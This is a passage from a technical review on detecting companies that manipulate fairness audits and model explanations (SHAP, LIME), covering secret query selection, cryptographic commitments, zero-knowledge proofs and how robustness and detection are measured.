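A company that recognises an audit can change its answers to direct queries. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the results.

They also calculated that, to pass the audit, a company must falsify at least (*d* − ε) × *n* answers, where *d* is the true gap in approval rates, ε is the gap the auditor tolerates, and *n* is the number of people in the smaller group. With 200 men and 200 women, hiding one percentage point of the gap takes two false answers. An auditor might include 20 people whose correct answers are already known, perhaps from the company's public service. If the company can't recognise them, the chance that at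 least one receives a false answer is only about 10%.

An auditor can resist this by learning enough from the answers to constrain what the company can do next. Yan and Zhang (2022) studied an auditor who knows in advance what class of model the company uses and chooses each query based on earlier answers. For instance, if a lender scores people by a weighted sum of ten features, eleven well-chosen queries determine the whole formula. A false answer would then commit the lender to a false formula, which its later scores would contradict.

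This works badly for flexible models. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) derived conditions under which no efficient audit of this kind exists, and tested the idea on modern models for tabular data. Audits get harder as models become more flexible. With a large enough model, a company can give the auditor whatever answers it likes while losing little accuracy, because the answers to one set of queries hardly constrain the answers to others. The paper concludes that regulators need either more than query access or certificates from the company.

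Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. They give the auditor a private set of cases with known correct answers. The auditor checks whether the company's answers are fair and close enough to the correct ones. The set must stay secret because a company that knows it and the permitted error can always find answers that pass both checks, provided any exist.

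The secret version's detection rate depends on how far the company must depart from the correct answers to look fair. In the researchers' model, the rate is 0 if no departure is necessary and rises to 1 as the necessary departure approaches the permitted error. The researchers assume that an honest company's answers always fall within that error. A lender that sincerely corrects for past discrimination might not meet this assumption, because the "correct" answers may come from biased decisions.

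The auditor may instead have a second, possibly unreliable source of the same model's decisions, such as another interface. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tested whether the two sources agree, using the Adult Income data. The test caught 80% of companies that changed answers at random, but only 57% of those that shifted scores.

Godinot and colleagues' protocol keeps the company from knowing which answers the auditor will use. The company answers a long list of cases and sends the auditor a short digest of its answers, so that it cannot change them later. The auditor then retrieves a few answers with private information retrieval, a technique in which the company processes an encrypted request without learning which entries were requested.

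Suppose the list contains 5,000 men and 5,000 women. Hiding one percentage point of the gap between their approval rates in the full list takes 50 false answers, the same proportion as before. But if approval rates are near 50%, the gap in a secret sample of 200 men and 200 women typically differs from the gap in the full list by about 5 points. To have an 84% chance of passing, the company must lower the gap by another 5 points, which brings the total to 300 false answers. This raises the chance that 20 known cases expose the company from about 10% to 46%. But an honest company whose gap is close to the limit faces the same sampling error and could fail by chance.

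The protocol protects tests of outcomes better than it protects SHAP, which relies on artificial inputs. The company can't tell which cases the auditor will use, but it may still recognise an artificial input and answer it by a different rule.

### Fixing the model with a commitment

All these methods try to catch a company using one model for customers and another for the auditor. A cryptographic commitment addresses the substitution itself. Before the audit, the company runs the model's weights through a commitment scheme and publishes the resulting short string. The string reveals nothing about the weights ("hiding"), and the company cannot later find different weights that fit it ("binding").

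Suppose a lender's model deducts 30 points from women, and the lender commits to it with a string computed from the model's weights. If the lender later answers the auditor with a version that deducts nothing, that version won't match the string. The auditor can't detect the mismatch from the scores alone, so the lender must either reveal the weights, so that the auditor can recompute the string, or prove that its answers came from the committed weights.

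A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it calculated an explanation correctly from its model's weights. The company's program performs the calculation and produces a file that the auditor's program can check. An honest company can always produce a valid proof, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement. The auditor learns nothing about the weights beyond what the outputs reveal.

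### Proving an explanation

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, applied these tools to LIME. The explanation is harder to prove than a single score, because LIME draws random variations of the applicant's record, and a company could choose convenient ones. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The company commits to the model's weights and to a secret random number. The type and size of the model are public, and the company fixes LIME's settings in advance.
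2. The applicant sends her record and a random number of her own.
3. The company adds the two random numbers and uses the sum to generate the variations. Neither side can control the sum, so the company can't select the variations.
4. The company runs the committed model on every variation and fits LIME's linear model to the outputs.
5. It sends the applicant the decision, the explanation and a proof that it carried out these steps correctly.
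6. Her software checks the proof against the published commitment.

Proving every step of the linear fit would be slow, so the proof shows only that the fit is close to the best possible. The company supplies a second calculation that gives a lower limit on the error of any fit. If the limit is 10.00 and the reported fit has an error of 10.02, its error is at most 0.02 above the lowest possible. Checking the two numbers takes much less work than finding the fit again.

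Yadav and colleagues tested the proofs on three data sets, including Adult Income and German Credit, with 300 variations per explanation. Producing a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors (though the program wasn't written to use them in parallel), and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The proofs were at most about 13 kilobytes. For one version of LIME, they report 1.17 minutes per proof. At that rate, proofs for 1,000 applicants would take about 20 hours to produce and under two minutes to check.

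The models were very small, with two layers of 16 units in the neural networks and five or six trees in the random forests. Converting the networks to the number format that the proof software requires reduced their accuracy by about one percentage point. The measurements show that the method is practical for a modest credit model, but they don't show whether it would be practical for a large one.

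A comparable system for SHAP may not exist yet. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves Shapley values in zero knowledge, but these measure how much each training example contributes to a model, not how much each feature contributes to a score. With ten features and 100 background people, a proof of an exact interventional SHAP calculation would have to cover about 100,000 model outputs, compared with 300 in ExpProof. If proving time grew in proportion, one proof would take more than six hours. This is a crude estimate, because some of the time is fixed and a better design could reduce the total. Linear SHAP would need far less computation, since each attribution depends only on the feature's weight, the applicant's value and its average value.

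### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof establishes that a calculation followed its specification, even if the specification is misleading. For example, the lender described earlier, which scores real people by gender and artificial inputs by loan repayments, could commit to that model and correctly prove that gender's Shapley value is 0. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't prevent a company from training a model to produce harmless explanations, and suggest a proof of the training process as a remedy. Godinot and colleagues mention such a proof for decision trees trained under a fairness constraint.

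The background data raise the same problem. A SHAP proof could include a commitment to the reference records, which would stop the company from swapping them later, but the company could still commit to the men with long job histories from the start and halve gender's attribution. The auditor would still have to draw the sample or test it. The choice of value function also falls outside the proof. If the specification calls for interventional values, the proof confirms that the company calculated them, but the auditor must decide whether they answer the question.

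If the company codes the features before the proof begins, the proof does not cover that step. A proof that starts from the original records and includes the coding rule would show whether the company followed the rule, but not whether the rule was reasonable.

Commitments also cannot reveal how the company selected its model, because the company makes them after the selection. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes changing a model's parameters by hand from training many models and keeping a convenient one. An auditor with the code and training data can find manual changes, but selection is much harder to detect because retraining the chosen model from the same code and data gives the same result. The paper proposes combining code and data audits with the kind of advance plan that Sharma and colleagues recommend.

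Score exchanges happen after the calculation, so whether a proof detects them depends on who checks it. In the four-person university example, the model gave the first woman 0.9 and the intermediary passed on 0.8. If the proof covers the score and she receives the proof herself, her software will reject 0.8. If only the intermediary receives the proof, it is still valid for 0.9, but she has no way of knowing that her score was changed.

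### Using an interpretable model from the start

A lender could avoid much of this by making its decisions with a model that people can read, such as a short table of points. An auditor could then see a deduction of 30 points for women in the table itself, without computing Shapley values. This works only if the readable model makes the actual decisions. If it only imitates a more complicated model, it is a surrogate with the problems described above.

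The table shows what each measure does about the four places where an explanation can mislead.

| Measure | Outputs on artificial inputs | Background data | Feature coding | Assignment of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret selection of queries | Still open | Not needed for comparing approval rates | Still open | May reveal a gap, but not its cause |
| Commitment alone | Still open | Prevents later changes, if it includes the records | Prevents later changes, if it includes the rule | Still open |
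| Commitment and proof of the explanation | Closed against a separate audit model, but not against a model built to mislead | Shows which records the company used, not whether they are representative | Shows that the company followed the rule, if the proof includes it | Closed if people check the proof for the score they receive |
| Published interpretable model | Closed, because the rule is visible | The auditor can choose it | Visible, but the company still chooses it | Closed if the auditor recalculates the scores people received |

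An interpretable model does best overall, but the company has to give up confidentiality and perhaps some accuracy. The loss of accuracy can be small. On German Credit, Bordt and colleagues' logistic regression was 74% accurate and their more complicated model 76%. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

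A company can still choose a model that suits it from many interpretable ones. A points table with hundreds of entries is not much easier to understand than a black box. Popoola and Sheppard warn that a fair explanation doesn't make a model fair.

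## How robustness and detection are measured

Researchers judge manipulations, defences and detectors by a few measures, and the same experiment can look like a success by one measure and a failure by another.

### Rank and relative fall

The most common measure is the protected feature's rank, often summarized as the share of people for whom it comes first. Rank is easy to read but ignores the size of the attribution. If income's attribution is 9 points, shrinking gender's from −10 to −8 moves gender to second place, while shrinking it from −30 to −10 leaves gender first.

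The relative fall in the attribution captures that loss, but it is unstable when the starting value is small, since a change from −0.002 to −0.001 counts as 50%. It is also confusing when the sign changes. *Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) reports a "200% reduction" in a protected feature's importance. A 200% fall would take an attribution from −0.1 to +0.1, which reverses the feature's apparent direction but leaves it as important as before. An auditor needs the two signed values rather than the percentage.

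### Comparing whole rankings

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all *n* features in two explanations:

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the number of places that feature *i* moves. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders about 0 and reversed orders −1.

Every feature counts equally in the correlation, so it can stay high even when the one feature that matters to the audit moves a long way. Suppose gender falls from first to fourth among ten features, and the three features it passes each move up one place. The squared moves add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and the correlation is still 0.93. With 29 features, gender could fall from first to eighteenth and the correlation would be 0.92. Mia and Pritom found almost the same value, 0.9227, for an explanation with 29 features, and took it as a sign of minimal change. The correlation doesn't show which features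 moved, though in their case they could see that it was mainly lower-ranked ones.

Researchers can also compare an explanation with the features that the model uses, as Carmichael and Scheirer did. This requires a model whose workings they know and a definition of the correct answer. For linear models, they often use the model's coefficients as the correct answer. In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) scored explanations of logistic regressions against known correct answers. On a data set of credit applicants, three gradient-based methods reached a rank correlation of 1.00, but SHAP reached 0.29.

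If the correct answers are the coefficients, this result doesn't necessarily mean SHAP is wrong. Linear SHAP values also depend on the person's own values, so someone with an average income correctly receives 0 for income, however large the coefficient. Gradient x Input, which multiplies the gradient by the person's own value, also scored 0.29.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (a Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well), raise another objection: measures based on the order and sign of feature weights ignore their size. Suppose one model has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for its two features, and another has weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The order and signs are the same, so these measures give any explanation the same score for both models, even though the first relies more on its main feature.

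### Stability under small changes

Stability measures need no correct answer, because they compare a method's explanations with each other. The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in the attributions φ relative to the change in the input, among inputs *x*′ close to *x*:

$$L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the attributions within a fixed distance of *x*, without dividing by the distance between the inputs. Programs usually estimate both measures by trying random nearby inputs, so the true maximum may be higher than the estimate.

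Suppose a linear model adds 2 points for every £1,000 of income and deducts 30 points from women. If half the people in the background dataset are women, a woman's gender attribution is −15. If her income rises by £500, her income attribution rises by 1 point and her gender attribution stays the same. With income measured in thousands of pounds, the Lipschitz estimate is 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the maximum sensitivity for changes of up to £500 is 1.

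If the company supplies a background that is nine tenths female, every woman's gender attribution shrinks from −15 to −3, which understates gender by 80%. The explanation is as stable as before, with a Lipschitz estimate of 2 and a maximum sensitivity of 1, because the background changes the size of the gender attribution but not how the explanation responds to income.

A correct explanation can also look unstable. If a model's score jumps by 40 points at an income cut-off, efficiency requires the total attribution to jump by 40 points too. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) criticise existing robustness measures for largely ignoring such differences in output, and argue that a measure should reveal weaknesses in the explanation method, not the model. Relative output stability partly addresses the problem by dividing the change in the explanation by the change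 in the model's output.

Other measures use averages. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Explanation Reliability Index, defined as 1 / (1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation. Different versions of the index cover noisy inputs, redundant features, retrained models and shifts in the population. An explanation that never changes scores 1, even if it is wrong. If Δ is measured with an ordinary distance, the index also depends on units. A drift of 1 point gives 0.5, but the same drift gives 0.99 if the lender divides all its scores by 100. Sengupta and colleagues limit the index to small, non-adversarial changes and don't present it as a replacement for tests of correctness.

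A robustness measure that perturbs the inputs can leave the protected feature unchanged. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) computes its credibility index by adding random noise to each numerical feature in proportion to its value, and it leaves categorical features alone. It therefore never varies gender when gender is coded as a categorical feature. A numerical feature with a value of 0, such as the savings of someone who has none, also receives no noise.

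### The Explainability Stability Index

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measure how explanations drift when someone deliberately alters the inputs to change a model's predictions. For each perturbation size ε, they average the absolute change in attribution over all features and people, which gives the drift *D*(ε). The Explainability Stability Index (ESI) is

$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{D(\varepsilon)}{D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\, d\varepsilon$$

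The index is 0.5 if the drift grows linearly with perturbation size, and close to 0 if the smallest perturbation already causes the full drift. The formula divides by the final drift, so doubling the drift at every perturbation size leaves the index unchanged. The index therefore describes how early the drift occurs as perturbations grow, but not how large the drift is.

Rajhans and Khawarev ran experiments on four security data sets, one of phishing websites and three of network traffic (UNSW-NB15, NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021). On each, they trained a random forest and an XGBoost model, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. They used interventional TreeSHAP on 256 test examples and perturbed each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They calculated the index with two methods of perturbing the inputs, ZOO and Square Attack.

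| Data set | Random forest, ZOO | XGBoost, ZOO | Random forest, Square | XGBoost, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.287 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.155 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214 | 0.159 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.176 |

All the values are well below 0.5, so much of the drift appeared at the smallest perturbations. The lowest, 0.056, is about what the index would be if all the drift had occurred in the first of the nine steps, assuming the integral was approximated with straight lines between steps.

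XGBoost had a lower index than the random forest on all four data sets under ZOO, but a higher one on HIKARI-2021 under Square Attack. In that case, XGBoost's drift was about ten times as large as the random forest's, but XGBoost received the better score because its drift grew more gradually. The tenfold difference is hard to interpret, because TreeSHAP explained XGBoost in log-odds and the random forest in probabilities. Rajhans and Khawarev recommend reading the index together with the absolute drift.

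In their tests on the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy averaged 98% over all perturbation sizes under ZOO, but only 36% under Square Attack. ZOO estimates how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, but within one branch of a decision tree the output stays constant. ZOO is therefore a poor test of this model, and can make a defence look stronger than it is. XGBoost's attributions still drifted under ZOO, so its steady predictions were little evidence that its explanations were stable.

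The index measures only what happens when the applicants' records change, so it doesn't test for biased background data or altered answers to artificial inputs.

### Six manipulations in security data

Mia and Pritom compared six published manipulations of SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients explanations. They used four tabular data sets, on phishing, malware, network intrusion and fraudulent online shops, which ranged from 1,140 to about 236,000 records. The models were a logistic regression, XGBoost and two neural networks. In each data set, they treated one feature, such as whether a website used HTTPS, as protected.

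| What the manipulation changed | Explanation method | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of neighbours in a ranked list | SHAP | Average absolute attribution went from 0.1 to almost 0 |
| Answers to artificial inputs | SHAP and LIME | The feature lost first place in many SHAP explanations and left LIME's top five |
| The input under explanation | SHAP | Rank correlation with the original explanation stayed at 0.92 |
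| The input under explanation | Integrated Gradients | 8% success on one data set, none on the other three |
| The model's parameters | LIME | Average relevance fell from 0.35 to 0.14, and the rank from first to third |
| The selection of background data | SHAP | The sign of the attribution reversed |

Mia and Pritom conclude that the four manipulations designed to hide a protected feature are all highly effective, but their individual results are more mixed. Selecting the background data had consistent effects on two kinds of SHAP calculation, but with TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP the protected feature's importance stayed about the same while that of other features changed. Altering the model's parameters reduced its F1 score on the intrusion data from 82.1 to 76.9, a drop that an auditor might notice.

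The baseline for the score-exchange result is a problem. The attribution of 0.1 came from a model that used the protected feature, whereas the manipulated version started from a model that ignored it and then exchanged scores between neighbours. Some of the fall in attribution, perhaps most of it, may therefore be correct, because the underlying model did not use the feature. A fairer comparison would explain the same model before and after the exchanges.

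When the exchanges moved scores further, SHAP did reveal the protected feature, which agrees with Yuan and Dasgupta's finding that heavier distortion is easier to see. Mia and Pritom list the use of several explanation methods as the defence against score exchanges. But when they tried KernelSHAP and LIME as second methods, the results were similar to those from SHAP's permutation-based algorithm.

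The failure against Integrated Gradients is also uncertain. The original researchers reported success rates of at least 97.5% but published no code, so Mia and Pritom wrote their own version and tested it on 50 examples per data set. No successes in 50 attempts is good evidence that their version succeeds less than about 6% of the time, but weak evidence about the original. The paper shows one example of each manipulation, without repeated runs or error margins, and doesn't measure how often any detector would catch them.

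### Benchmarks without an opponent

OpenXAI provides eleven measures of explanation quality, six explanation methods, seven real data sets and one synthetic one. The synthetic data have independent features and well-separated clusters, so an accurate model should rely on the features the data's designers intended. The fairness measures compare the quality of explanations between groups, such as men and women, but don't test whether the model treats those groups fairly.

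Quantus, a larger toolkit introduced in *Quantus* (2023), is still in development. Its latest version dates from July 2025, according to pepy.tech, which tracks Python packages. Its PyPI page lists more than 35 measures in six categories. The robustness measures change the input slightly and assume that the model's output stays about the same. Another measure checks completeness, also called efficiency, which a manipulated explanation can still satisfy. The researchers who devised the measures haven't verified the toolkit's versions of them, according to a warning on the same page.

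OpenXAI and Quantus describe no measures that involve a company preparing a model, sample or list of scores to mislead the auditor. The closest thing to a benchmark for this is an experiment by Rawal and colleagues, who recreated the manipulated models of Slack and colleagues and tested whether measures of explanation quality would rate a correct explanation above a misleading one.

Their own measure, AXE, works without artificial inputs:

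1. Take the *n* features that the explanation ranks highest for one person.
2. Find the real people most similar to that person on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's decision for the person from its decisions for these neighbours.
4. Repeat this for everyone and report the share of correct predictions.

In all ten combinations of data set and manipulated model, AXE scored the explanation that named the protected feature at least 0.955 and the misleading explanations at most 0.765. A standard measure based on how the output changes when the most important features are altered failed in three of the ten cases, and one that alters the unimportant features instead failed in seven. Both measures depend on the model's outputs for altered inputs, which is where the manipulated models behave differently.

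AXE passed all ten cases, but this is limited evidence that it is reliable. Even if the cases were independent, a measure that failed a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. The models based their predictions for real people on a single feature, and Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand. They didn't test any honest models, so the experiment doesn't measure how often AXE raises false alarms.

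An explanation can also score well on AXE by naming features that predict a decision without causing it. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a high income and rejects everyone else, and three quarters of men but only a quarter of women have high incomes. If there are equal numbers of men and women, an explanation that names gender would still score about 0.75. If gender and income matched perfectly, it would score 1, the same as an explanation that names income. AXE can show that an explanation has left out the most informative feature, but it can't always establish which of several related features the model uses.

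### How much variation is ordinary

An auditor has to know how much explanations vary without manipulation before treating a difference as manipulation. SHAP estimates change with which coalitions and background people are sampled, and retraining the model adds variation.

Suppose an auditor estimates one woman's gender attribution 20 times, drawing new coalitions each time. The estimates average −2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the 95% confidence interval for the average is about −2.2 to −1.8. The company reports −1.0. If that figure is an average over many runs, it is clearly incompatible with the auditor's result. If it comes from a single run, the auditor should compare it with the range in which one new run would usually fall, about −3.1 to −0.9. The company's figure is just inside that range, so it is unusually small but could be honest.

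The interval covers only the variation between runs, so it can't reveal a biased background sample that all the runs share.

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) proposes the Feature Stability Index to measure how much a feature's SHAP values vary between retrained models. The index divides their standard deviation across models by the feature's average importance. If gender has an average importance of 0.05 and a typical standard deviation of 0.04, the index is 0.8, and another training run without manipulation could easily produce a noticeably different attribution. High values usually come from features that are closely related to other features. Protected features often are, so an auditor should expect more ordinary variation in their attributions.

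*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) measures stability by averaging the cosine similarity of SHAP values for similar inputs, and acknowledges that the result "inherits explainer noise". Cosine similarity also ignores overall size, so halving every attribution in one explanation doesn't change its similarity to the other.

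Rajhans and Khawarev repeated their ESI experiments under ZOO with five random seeds, and the results varied enough that a single run could mislead. The random forest's average lead over XGBoost was 0.125 on the phishing data, with a standard deviation of 0.087 between runs. On UNSW-NB15 the lead was smaller but better established, averaging 0.067 with a standard deviation of 0.015. The 95% confidence interval for the average lead excludes zero on these two data sets but not on the other two. On NF-ToN-IoT, XGBoost had the higher index in two of the five runs.

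*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that unmanipulated surrogate models also vary in accuracy from group to group. A detector therefore has to find a difference in accuracy between groups that is larger than these models normally show.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 2% of audited models are manipulated, and a detector flags 95% of them (its sensitivity) and 5% of unmanipulated models (its false-positive rate). Among 1,000 models, it flags 19 of the 20 manipulated ones and 49 of the 980 unmanipulated ones. Only 19 of the 68 flagged models, or 28%, are actually manipulated.

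In general, if *p* is the share of manipulated models, *s* the sensitivity and *a* the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,a}$$

| Manipulated models | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 5% | 28% |
| 2% | 95% | 1% | 66% |
| 20% | 95% | 5% | 83% |
| 2% | 20% | 5% | 8% |

The last row shows what could happen if companies learn to evade the detector. Sensitivity falls while honest companies trigger as many false alarms as before, so an alarm becomes weak evidence of manipulation. The false-positive rate alone wouldn't reveal this.

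An alarm can still be a good reason to look further. In the original example, a second alarm from a test with the same error rates would raise the chance of manipulation from 28% to 88%, provided the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests flag a lender because it has an honest but unusual rule for rare applicants, the second alarm adds almost no evidence of manipulation. A different kind of test, such as checking the company's background sample against the original records, is more useful than a second test of the model's outputs on artificial inputs.

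A pass is more informative in this example. Only one of the 932 models that pass is manipulated, or about 0.1%. But only 2% of the models were manipulated to begin with, and nobody knows the true share among real audits.

### What the existing tests cover

The experimental evidence comes largely from a few small tabular data sets, partly because researchers want to compare their results with earlier ones. A typical German Credit test set has 200 people, so a measured success rate of 80% has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points, and reusing the same records in more papers doesn't reduce it.

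Many of the manipulated models decide real cases using only one protected feature. The correct explanation is then obvious, which is useful for a first test, but a lender would be more likely to combine a modest gender penalty with many legitimate features. A detector that detects a complete change of rule could easily miss a change that small.

Pachl and colleagues reviewed more than 70 publications up to March 2024 and described research on attacks that alter only the explanation as "sparse". They found that most of the attacks targeted explanations of single predictions, and that there was little work on text, graphs or time series. Mia and Pritom use larger data sets and widen the range of applications, but their data are also tabular, and they leave out very large models.

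Tests against an attacker who adapts are even rarer, and they have produced some of the least encouraging results. CAD-Detect and the statistical tests of Laberge and colleagues failed against attackers who had prepared for them, although the knockoffs of Blesch and colleagues performed better.

### What a fair evaluation would report

A fair test needs many honest models as well as manipulated ones. If a detector raises no alarm for 59 honest models, researchers can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, they need 299 with no alarms. Some of the honest models should have sharp cut-offs, closely related features and unusual but legitimate rules, because auditors will meet such models. Researchers should choose the detector's threshold on one group of models and report the error rates, with confidence intervals,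 on another.

Evaluators should also test the detector against both a company that doesn't know about it and one that does. When the company knows about the detector, the report should state what it knew, including the threshold, the auditor's reference records and the timing of the queries. The largest undetected reduction in the protected feature's attribution is a better result to report than a detection rate alone, because it shows how much a company can gain by evading the detector. Lafargue and colleagues did this for approval rates, so a regulator can see from their results how much a dishonest sample could conceal.

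Researchers should report the signed attribution before and after the manipulation, separately for each group, along with its rank and how much it varies between repeated runs. They should also report the gap in outcomes between groups, since an attribution may fall because the model has become fairer. The results should also include any loss of accuracy, the number of queries and the records the auditor needed.

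The correct answer is unusually easy to establish for score exchanges because researchers can keep the original scores. They could vary how far the scores move, how often exchanges happen and whether they always favour the same group. They could then report the rarest exchanges that a detector finds with a given number of queries. The unmanipulated cases should include rankers whose scores legitimately depend on who else is in the list.
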